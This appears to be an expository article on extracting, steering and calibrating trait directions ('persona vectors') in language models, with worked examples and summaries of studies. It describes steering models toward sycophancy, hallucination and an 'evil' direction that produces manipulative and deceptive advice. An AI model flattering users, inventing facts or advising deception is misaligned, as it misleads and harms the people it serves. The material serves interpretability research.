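# Personality directions in language models: extraction, steering and calibration

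## What a personality direction is

A personality direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity along which one of its character traits grows stronger or weaker. The trait may come from psychology, like extraversion, or from complaints about chatbots, like sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, which differ in a fairly consistent way between flattering answers and blunt ones. That difference gives the direction for sycophancy. Researchers can estimate the trait by measuring how far a list lies along the direction, and they can change the trait in the text that follows by pushing the list further along it.

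Readings and pushes are both numbers, but they have no familiar unit, so someone has to measure how much flattery a reading of 12 or a push of 1.5 corresponds to. Calibration consists of this measurement and a check on questions that weren't used in it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) uses the word "cat" as an example in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer turns it into an ID number, say 1777, and the model looks up that number in a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. The layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. After the last layer, the model converts the result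 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

Each layer reads the current activation and adds its output to it instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. It consists of the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This makes outside intervention easy, because a researcher can add their own vector at, say, layer 20, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

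A direction is a weighted combination of all the entries in the residual stream. Researchers look for traits such as sycophancy in directions rather than in single entries because the individual entries have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior.

### Reading by projection, writing by addition

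Researchers usually compute a direction *v* for sycophancy by subtracting the average activation under a prompt that suppresses the trait from the average under a prompt that elicits it. To read the trait from an activation *h*, they project *h* onto *v* by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the products. If *v* has length 1, the result is how far *h* extends along *v*. For example, with two entries instead of thousands, the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

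Studies differ in which tokens they take activations from. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of models playing economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, averages the activations over all tokens of the response and projects the average onto the direction. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt. This projection predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait before the model has written any of it.

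Writing a trait, which the field calls steering, takes one addition at each token:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

The multiplier *α* is the steering strength. A positive value pushes toward the trait, a negative value pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Lambert illustrates the effect with a direction for "evil". At a strength of 0.5 the model gives slightly less ethical advice, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

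In the toy example, a strength of 2 moves (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), and the projection rises from 5 to 7. Steering with a direction of length 1 always raises the projection at that layer by exactly the strength. The effect on the text is far less predictable, because the remaining layers, which are not linear, turn the altered activation into words.

Strengths are also hard to compare across papers, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) scales every direction to length 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, keep the original length from the subtraction and try strengths from 0 to 6. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, set the size of the push relative to the average length of the activations at the layer where they intervene.

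A direction that is good for reading a trait may also be mediocre for steering it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a geometric reason. Suppose a model represents "cat" and "happy" along two directions that are not at right angles. Projecting onto the "cat" direction then picks up some happiness as well. A clean detector for "cat" has to be at right angles to "happy", so it points somewhere other than the model's own "cat" direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells that found a similar gap for personality, where linear directions for human traits worked well for reading and less well for steering.

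### Traits, personas and the Big Five

A trait is a describable tendency in a model's responses. A persona is the whole character a model presents in a conversation, and it has many traits. The common name for a trait direction, "persona vector", is a little misleading because most persona vectors represent only one trait.

Lu and colleagues had three models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, and computed the average activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction with fantastical characters, such as bard and ghost, at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant, the persona a chatbot has when nobody asks for another, was close to the consultants' end. When they repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* were at the Assistant's end, and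 *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* were at the other.

Someone has to decide which traits to look for, and most personality studies borrow the list from psychology. The Big Five scheme describes human personality along five dimensions. Feng and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each end of each dimension, and Lambert reproduces their labels:

| Dimension | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
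| Openness | Inventive | Consistent |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | Careless |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | Solitary |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | Self-interested |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | Calm |

Personality traits such as extraversion vary by degree, and a person's score measures how strongly they show the trait. A direction computed from two opposite prompts represents the two ends of this range but none of the levels between them.

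Other studies start from what people worry about in chatbots. Jin and colleagues' three core traits are evil, sycophancy and hallucination (confidently stating invented facts). It is odd to call hallucination a character trait, but models can hallucinate more or less, and researchers can steer it like the other traits. Jin and colleagues also include optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy.

### How a judge model scores a response

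Researchers usually measure how sycophantic a response is with a second language model, called the judge. It receives the question, the response and a written rubric for the trait, and returns a trait score from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. Several of these studies use GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Jin and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking the single number it would print. A judge that splits its probability equally between 40 and 50 therefore gives a score of 45.

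The judge in Lu and colleagues' role experiment sorted responses into fully, somewhat or not role-playing instead of giving them numerical scores. These categories are enough for selecting examples but too coarse for a scale.

A separate coherence score, also from 0 to 100, rates whether the response is intelligible. Steering needs this score because steering too strongly garbles the text, and a high trait score on garbled text means little. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes a direction only from responses that score at least 50 on both the trait and coherence. Jin and colleagues set a stricter floor, a mean coherence of 75, when they compare steering methods. Coherence does not cover truth or safety, so a fluent fabrication can score 100.

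Responses to the same question vary a lot, and the judge is a language model that also makes errors. Jin and colleagues therefore sample ten responses to each question and average the scores. Plotting the mean trait score against the steering strength gives a response curve, which is the basis for calibration.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Projection and addition are sensible operations only if models store concepts in a suitable way. The assumption that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah splits it into two claims:

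1. Concepts combine by addition. The activation for an answer that is both flattering and funny contains the flattery vector plus the humour vector.
2. The intensity of a concept is the length along its direction. A more flattering answer has the same flattery vector, only longer.

In symbols, an activation is roughly *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + …, where each *v* is the direction of a concept and each *x* is the amount of it. If concepts combine by addition, one can hope to make an answer about architecture more sycophantic without changing its subject. Calibration depends on length along the direction tracking the degree of sycophancy. Otherwise, a projection of 10 might come from a less sycophantic answer than a projection of 5, and a larger push might not produce more of the trait.

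*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features as linear directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false, since language models arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle. (Olah's wording is more forgiving, since a feature with several dimensions can still count as linear if it adds and scales properly.) The weak version has a good deal of support, including for sycophancy, but Lee and colleagues object that it is very hard to refute. Success with one trait in one model doesn't establish anything about another trait or model. They want researchers to state the claim for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right for personality directions too.

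Their survey also separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. A proof connects the two claims, but only for a model's last layer, and people who steer traits mostly intervene near the middle.

The claim about intensity has exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that encode a value, such as a cosine, as a position along a line. Doubling such a feature gives a different or impossible cosine rather than more of the same one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also cautions against always reading magnitude as amount, though it expects the two to go together for properties that come in degrees, such as loudness. Sycophancy and extraversion seem to be such properties. Even so, Braun notes that beyond some point, a longer vector may change the meaning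 very little.

Calibration can work as long as the trait score keeps rising with the steering strength, even if the two are not strictly proportional. One can then measure the curve and look up the strength that produces a given score. Flat stretches and reversals cause problems because many strengths then produce the same score.

### From word arithmetic to persona vectors

The idea goes back to word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the same arithmetic to the activations of a running language model. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient", and adds the result to the model's activations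 as it processes another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed a wider set of such techniques, called representation engineering, and applied them to concepts such as honesty. Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the difference over many pairs of examples rather than using one. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automate the procedure for character traits. A language model writes the opposing prompts from a trait's name and a short description, and the rest runs without hand-picked examples. *VSPO* (2026), which gives a similar history, adds that the results can still depend heavily on how the vector is built, the choice of layer and the strength of the steering.

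### A sycophancy score of 40

To show what different levels of a trait look like, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a leading question about whether modern architecture lacks the charm of historical styles. With a requested sycophancy score of 20, the answer opened by calling the question "a nuanced one". At 40, it praised the question as insightful and said many people feel this way. At 60 it agreed outright, and at 80 it began with "Oh, absolutely!" The researchers picked these examples for readability. A requested score is a target for the average over many questions and responses, so individual answers can differ from it.

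Requested scores run from 20 to 80, but the model has no setting that takes these numbers directly. Jin and colleagues' controller is a small trained network that moves the activation along a path. Its setting is how long the movement lasts, which serves as the steering strength. For a requested sycophancy score of 40, the setting in their main experiment was 0.3834 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.1116 for Qwen3-8B and 0.2952 for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's setting was nearly four times Gemma's. Jin and colleagues found all three values by measuring each model's response curve.

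## Extracting a trait direction from two opposite prompts

Most trait directions come from a contrast between two prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, with the model answering the same questions under both. Chen and colleagues automated this method for persona vectors, and their version has become standard and been rerun in many later studies.

### From a trait description to a set of answers

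A strong language model takes a trait's name and a short description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), forty questions and a rubric for the judge. Half of the questions are used to extract the direction, and the other half to test it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) describes this original method before simplifying it for its own study.

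The prompts describe the trait explicitly. For impoliteness, *Persona Matters* uses the instruction "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy." For sycophancy, the instruction is to agree with users even when that makes the answer less accurate. The questions should allow the trait to appear without naming it. One question for "evil" is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. An example of an evil answer in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

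Five prompts and twenty questions make 100 combinations for each pole. The original method samples ten responses per combination, or 1,000 per pole. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generate only one per combination, as do Kocielnik and colleagues, who publish some of theirs. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B how it likes to spend a free afternoon. Its response to a "risk-seeking and bold" prompt described grabbing a skateboard and heading for the skate park, while its response to a "cautious and risk-averse" prompt described a preference for reading something "from a reputable source".

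Models don't always follow the prompt, so a judge model scores every response for the trait and for coherence. Researchers discard incoherent responses and those whose trait score doesn't match the prompt, such as a polite answer to a prompt for rudeness. With the usual cutoff of 50 on both scores, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) keeps about 200 responses per condition.

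### Averaging and subtracting

Each remaining response now becomes a single vector per layer, the average of the activations at all its tokens. *SYNC* (2026), a study of steering several personas, justifies the average by noting that a whole response carries a persona, rather than any one token in it. Let *h*⁺ stand for these vectors under the eliciting prompts and *h*⁻ for those under the suppressing prompts. The trait direction at that layer is

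*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so whatever the wallet question contributes (money, neighbors, English grammar) appears in both means and cancels. Ideally only the trait remains. Steering uses the rule from the previous section, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that flattering answers average (3, 1) and blunt ones (1, 0). The direction is then

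*v* = (3 − 1, 1 − 0) = (2, 1)

Steering the activation (1.5, 0.2) with a strength of 0.5 gives

(1.5, 0.2) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2.5, 0.7)

This *v* has a length of √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, so the projection has to be divided by that length:

- before steering: (1.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / √5 = 3.2 / √5 ≈ 1.43
- after steering: (2.5 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) / √5 = 5.7 / √5 ≈ 2.55

The projection rises by 1.12, which is half the length of *v*. On the same scale, the average blunt answer is at 0.89 and the average flattering answer is at 3.13. The activation therefore started about a quarter of the way from blunt to flattering and ended about three quarters of the way. If *v* keeps its original length, steering with a strength of 1 always moves the activation by the full distance between the two averages.

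### Mean difference, principal component or probe

Subtracting the means requires no training and, as Kocielnik and colleagues point out, assumes only that the model represents the trait linearly. Other estimators compute a different direction from the same activations.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. In representation engineering, each point is the difference between two activations, one from a flattering prompt and one from a blunt prompt. The method can extract a dominant pattern from noisy pairs, but the largest spread may have little to do with the trait. If the flattering prompt makes some answers much longer and leaves others unchanged, the analysis may find a direction that reflects answer length. Centering the differences first causes another problem because it subtracts the mean difference.

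A logistic probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum predicts which prompt produced a response. These weights form a direction. A ridge probe predicts a number instead of a category, which makes it suitable for graded trait scores, and it penalizes large weights. Probes detect a trait well because they give more weight to entries that reliably separate the poles, but this can be a drawback for steering.

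The example with two entries shows why. The poles differ by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second. Suppose the first entry also varies a lot among answers of the same kind, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the entries vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

(2 / 2², 1 / 0.5²) = (0.5, 4)

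The direction now has nearly all its weight on the second entry. It separates flattering from blunt answers better than (2, 1) does, but steering along it hardly changes the first entry, where the two kinds of answer differ most.

*The Steerable Self* compares three interventions for the Big Five traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition along the mean-difference direction raised the judge's mean scores by about 25% at the best layer, and it worked toward both the high and the low end of the traits. (If the 25% is relative, a score of 40 would become 50.) Neither steering with a probe's direction nor directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction, produced a reliable change. All three methods peaked at the same layers, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the failures.

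Ablation always sets the projection to zero, and zero has no special meaning for a trait. In the example, ablation turns (1.5, 0.2) into (0.22, −0.44), which has a projection of 0, below the average blunt answer's 0.89. With other data, zero could fall between the blunt and flattering averages or above both. Ablation also has no adjustable strength, so it is poorly suited to producing degrees of a trait.

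Sheta's talk in *Not Neurotic Enough!* reports the same comparison in nearly the same words. It looks like a later account of the same study, so it provides little independent confirmation. Sheta reports that activation addition is the only method that reliably strengthens and weakens all five traits, and that the others achieve partial control at best. Sheta also reports that neuroticism resists steering in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with reliable control of all five. Agreeableness and extraversion responded best.

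Probes can do better than this. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains a probe for one trait, steers with it, and trains the probe for the next trait on the shifted activations. Its combined Big Five profiles beat those of simpler steering methods. *SYNC* also uses an alternative that freezes the model's weights and trains only the direction. Training optimizes the direction using the probabilities that the model assigns to the contrasting responses, so it doesn't depend on a difference that happens to be good for reading the trait. This takes more compute because every persona needs its own training run.

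The mean difference is the sensible default for steering. It takes the least compute, and Jin and colleagues found that it produced higher trait scores than a principal component or a logistic probe on all three of their models.

### Prompt tokens or response tokens

Another practical reason to average over the response, besides the one from *SYNC*, is that steering usually acts on response tokens, so it makes sense to compute the direction from the same kind of activations. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the original persona-vector study used response tokens after comparing them with prompt tokens.

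Taking activations at the last prompt token requires less work because, if the contrasting texts already exist, nobody needs to generate or judge answers. Most of the nine extraction methods that Kocielnik and colleagues compare work this way. However, at that point the model has processed an instruction to be sycophantic but hasn't yet produced a sycophantic answer, so the activation may represent the instruction as well as the coming behavior. Averaging over all prompt tokens is riskier because it includes the words of the system prompts, which differ between the poles by design.

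Response tokens have the opposite weakness. A model processes its own earlier tokens as it generates new ones, so its activations reflect the exclamation marks and stock phrases of a flattering answer as well as whatever produced them. *Persona Matters* computes directions from the prompt average, the last prompt token and the response average, and uses the response average in its experiments. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also extracts a direction at the first generated token, where the model has started to answer but has produced almost no text that could affect its activations.

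### Which layer

Every layer has its own direction, so researchers have to choose which layer to steer. Layers near the middle usually work best. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through each model for every trait. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, tried layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 for the Big Five and found steering most effective around layer 15.

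However, the best layer differs between models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted directions for 53 traits. Layer 20 most often gave the largest effect in Qwen3-8B, and layer 15 did in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Finding the best layer is slow, as testing five layers at six strengths in Qwen3-8B took almost ten hours per trait on a high-end GPU.

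*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports no systematic difference between layers. Unusually, its steering method adds a direction at all layers but only at the final token of the input. The text turned to gibberish at strengths above 0.4. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so the additions accumulate, which may partly explain the low limit.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, propose choosing the layer partly in advance and partly for each prompt. For each Big Five trait, they take 5,000 existing texts labeled high and 5,000 labeled low, and record the activation at the last token of each text. At each layer, the difference between the high and low means, scaled to length 1, gives a direction. They combine these into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separate high from low well, and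 then project the five trait directions onto a shared lower-dimensional space.

To choose a fixed layer for each trait, the method adds a very small push at one layer at a time while the model processes neutral prompts. It measures how much the next-token probabilities change and how often a different token becomes the most likely one. The layer with the largest combined change becomes the fixed layer. When a user's prompt arrives, a similar test on that prompt selects a second layer. The fixed layer gets 80% of the push and the prompt-specific layer gets 20%.

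In the test of this "hybrid", Llama-3-8B answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and a judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the score after steering toward the high end minus the score after steering toward the low end, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Trait | Fixed layer only | Prompt-specific layer only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.72 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
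| Extraversion | 1.50 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Neuroticism | 1.75 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.34 | 1.50 | 2.80 |
| Openness | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.64 |

The hybrid also beat the fixed layer on Gemma-3-4B, by a smaller margin, averaging 2.8 against 2.06. Giving a 20% share to a layer that does so badly alone helped surprisingly much. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small push at a sensitive layer shapes the opening of an answer, which influences everything after it. When they raised the share above 30%, steering became much weaker.

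An alternative explanation is that steering at two layers works better than steering at one, however the layers are chosen. None of the three conditions steers at two fixed layers, so the comparison can't rule this out. The tests for choosing a layer also measure how much the output changes, not whether it changes toward the trait, so a layer where any push disrupts the model would score well too. The results support steering at more than one layer more clearly than they support choosing layers separately for each prompt.

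### The whole residual stream or a few attention heads

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP then processes each token separately. Attention consists of a few dozen heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. Researchers usually steer the residual stream, where the attention and MLP outputs accumulate, but a difference computed there can include a lot that is unrelated to the trait.

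Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that produce a persona. They computed the usual mean differences, with five prompt pairs and twenty questions, but separately for the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP in every layer. The direction in the residual stream changed slowly through the early layers, turned sharply at the attention part of one layer (20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant.

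Izawa and colleagues next scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the direction for the whole attention output. A high score means the head contributes a lot to the persona. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits, and they call these style modulation heads. The traits ranged from evil and sycophancy to humor and "loser" (chronic helplessness), so the heads seem to handle style in general, while the direction within their output determines which trait appears.

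Izawa and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring heads causally contribute to a trait by setting their outputs to zero under prompts that demanded it. The trait score fell sharply, and zeroing random heads did not produce this drop. Coherence stayed intact when the high-scoring heads were zeroed.

Steering through these heads also preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to intervene by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. They tested each trait twice, strengthening it under a neutral prompt and suppressing it under a prompt that told the model to show it. The three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. When humor was strengthened in Qwen, the score was 60.7 with the heads and 17.8 with the conventional choice, the residual stream after the MLP.

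On Llama, steering the residual stream just after attention worked better than steering the heads only for strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination. This suggests that these behaviors involve more than style. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, several layers contained such heads, so finding and steering all of them would take more work, and the advantage may be smaller. The residual stream is still the easier choice for a first experiment, but the heads are worth the effort if coherence breaks down before the trait is strong enough.

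### How extraction fails

Extraction fails most obviously when the model refuses to show the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce evil answers, which left no positive examples to average. A partial refusal can be worse because it is easier to miss. If a model refuses half of the evil prompts and nobody filters out the refusals, the difference between the poles partly represents refusing.

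Kocielnik and colleagues left out the filter in their simplified version, which let unsuitable responses through. OLMo-3-7B answered the question about a free afternoon with "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences" under both the bold and the cautious prompt. Such answers were included in both means and presumably brought them closer together. Other responses merely repeated the adjective from the prompt.

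Filtering can leave too few responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. These early versions can't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character instead ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and posed the questions as situations Alex might face. At the earliest points, the text was incoherent or showed no trait, so they couldn't extract a direction. The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Humor took much longer to emerge than evil and had barely done so by the end.

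Some versions that rarely passed the filter still produced directions that steered as strongly as later ones. But small samples are noisier. The random error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so ten responses leave about three times as much error as a hundred. Filtering can also unbalance the two poles. If evil answers pass for only four of the twenty questions while harmless answers pass for all of them, the topics no longer cancel, and the direction partly reflects the subject of those four questions.

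*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting across 50 behaviors and finds that steering works better for personality traits than for imitating public figures. For personality traits, steering reached an average trait score of 90.8, against 87.9 for a prompted Llama model. For public figures, it reached 51.4, against 89.1 for the prompted model. Imitating a public figure takes facts and opinions that a single direction apparently can't supply.

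Extraction can seem to succeed even though the two poles differ in something besides the trait, and these failures are the hardest to notice. Flattering answers may also be longer, or more excited. In the example with two entries, suppose the second entry tracks answer length. Steering along (2, 1) then makes answers longer as well as more flattering, and a judge who likes long answers may overrate the effect. If researchers know the direction for length, here (0, 1), they can subtract the part of *v* that lies along it, which leaves (2, 0).

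Steering a model toward a trait can also change its tone, as in an example published by Bhandari and colleagues. When Llama-3-8B is steered toward low conscientiousness, its answer begins with a plan to "just wing it" on an essay, which fits the trait. The answer then shifts from carelessness to a tantrum, with complaints about hating essays and everyone failing, and ends with "My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!"

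Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much such a side difference between prompts can matter. They tested risk-taking in a card game, where each further card can bring a reward or a loss, and in a similar game with balloons. One of their directions came from contrasting instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with cautious ones. Directions of this type made models take more risks in 11 of 16 tests. But "as many cards as possible" is also a request for a large number. When they built twelve more directions for such surface cues and subtracted them from the original ones, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained (95% interval: 18% to 47%). Directions for quantity alone changed the models' choices more than the risk instructions had.

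Reading the responses doesn't always show what a direction will do. In the same study, the persona-vector version used a fixed list of questions written for the Big Five. Three of the questions were about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, so the bold answers sounded disorganized. Steering with the resulting direction made the models rate themselves higher on conscientiousness and every other trait, even though the disorganized answers suggested it would lower conscientiousness.

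That direction also did not make the models bolder in the games. Kocielnik and colleagues tested five kinds of direction built from descriptions of a person, including the persona-vector version, on four models. These directions shifted answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted choices in the games in none of 40. Directions computed from the models' own cautious and bold moves changed behavior in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. A direction extracted from the way a model talks about risk may therefore change what the model says about risk without changing how it acts.

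## Telling one trait from another

A direction extracted for extraversion may make a model more outgoing, but it may also make the model more agreeable, less anxious or less like a chatbot. An extraversion score doesn't measure these other changes, so researchers have to check how much of the direction's effect is specific to extraversion before they calibrate it as a control for that trait.

### Angles between directions

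Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the previous section's toy example, the direction for flattery was (2, 1) and the one for answer length was (0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are √5 and 1, so their cosine similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Moving an activation one unit along the flattery direction therefore raises its projection onto the answer-length direction by about 0.45.

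Two random directions with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√*d* in size, where *d* is the number of entries, so for 4,096 entries it is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 between two trait directions is therefore much too large to be chance.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the automated persona-vector method to extract directions for all ten ends of the Big Five traits in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the directions "approximately orthogonal", meaning roughly at right angles. Opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosines, as they should, but some directions from different traits overlapped a lot:

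| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

"Approximately orthogonal" understates how much these pairs overlap. Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, which tends to portray calm people as reliable and outgoing people as a little sloppy.

### Side effects on the other traits

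Cosines describe the directions but not the text that steering produces. To measure side effects, researchers can steer one trait at a time and score the answers for every trait. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this for the Big Five in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They extracted the directions and steered the models with the two-layer method from their group's earlier study, and again used a questionnaire in interview form with answers rated from 1 to 5.

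The table shows their results for Llama after they adjusted the five directions to be exactly at right angles to each other. As in the earlier study's table, each number is the score after upward steering minus the score after downward steering.

| Steered trait | Openness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 3.00 | 1.90 | −3.00 | 2.70 |
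| Extraversion | 1.88 | **3.00** | −0.38 | −2.50 | 1.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | −1.11 | **2.89** | −2.00 | 2.56 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | −1.63 | −2.50 | **3.25** | −3.13 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 2.44 | 2.78 | −3.11 | **3.67** |

If the directions affected only their own traits, all the numbers outside the diagonal would be close to zero. In the first row, steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The four side effects in that row have an average size of (3.00 + 1.90 + 3.00 + 2.70) / 4 = 2.65, which is 91% of the intended effect. The same calculation gives 50% for extraversion, the most specific of the five directions. Raising any of the other four traits also made the model seem much less neurotic, as the neuroticism column shows. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that such changes are movements along a broader social axis rather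 than along separate traits.

Pushing the activation along one trait's direction can change another trait's score, even when the two directions are at right angles. For small pushes, the change in a score is roughly the dot product of the push and a sensitivity vector *g*, which lists how much the score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. Adjusting the trait directions doesn't change *g*. Suppose the openness direction is (1, 0), the neuroticism direction is (0, 1), and the neuroticism score has the sensitivity *g* = (−2, 2). One unit along the neuroticism direction then raises the neuroticism score by 2, and one unit along the openness direction lowers it by 2.

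The judge may exaggerate the coupling, because a warm, energetic answer can also seem more open and less neurotic, much as people assume likable strangers have other, unrelated virtues. Some of the coupling may also be realistic, since Big Five scores correlate in humans.

Bhandari and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the overlap between the directions, and none made the traits independent. On Llama, the strict version used for the table barely weakened the intended effects but reduced fluency. For extraversion, fluency ratings fell from 4.9 to 3.8 with upward steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 with downward steering. In the group's earlier study, separating agreeableness from openness had weakened steering considerably. Another version, which processes the traits one after another, reversed two of them, so that steering "up" lowered conscientiousness by 3.00 and extraversion by 3.13. They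 attribute this to the order of processing, but at least one direction came out as the exact opposite of the original, which looks more like a sign error than a loss of meaning.

In Ministral, the neuroticism direction had little effect on neuroticism. After the strict adjustment, it changed neuroticism by only −0.13 but extraversion by −1.13. Even without any adjustment, it changed neuroticism by only 0.7.

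The study concludes that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", but "slightly" seems too weak for side effects this large. The steering method also partly creates the shared subspace, because it projects all five directions onto a common lower-dimensional space. The results therefore show that the traits interfere with each other, but not that the model itself confines personality to a few dimensions.

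### Can traits be added?

Feng and colleagues found much smaller side effects than Bhandari and colleagues. They steered Qwen toward "outgoing" at a fixed strength of 1 and varied the strength for "compassionate" from −1 to 2. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. On average, each unit of "compassionate" strength added 5.3 points to agreeableness and 0.6 to extraversion, so the side effect was about 11% of the intended effect. The corresponding figure in Bhandari and colleagues' table is 66%.

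The studies also differ on how much steering neuroticism affects conscientiousness. When Feng and colleagues raised the strength for "nervous" from 0 to 2, the nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. In the table, steering neuroticism lowered conscientiousness 77% as much as it changed neuroticism.

The two studies used different models, extraction methods and scales, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Bhandari and colleagues tested all twenty cross-effects in each model, whereas Feng and colleagues tested a few selected pairs. The wider test is better evidence about personality traits in general, and it suggests they aren't independent. But Feng and colleagues' results show that particular pairs can be fairly separate. Anyone calibrating a trait needs a table of its side effects on other traits for their own model and directions.

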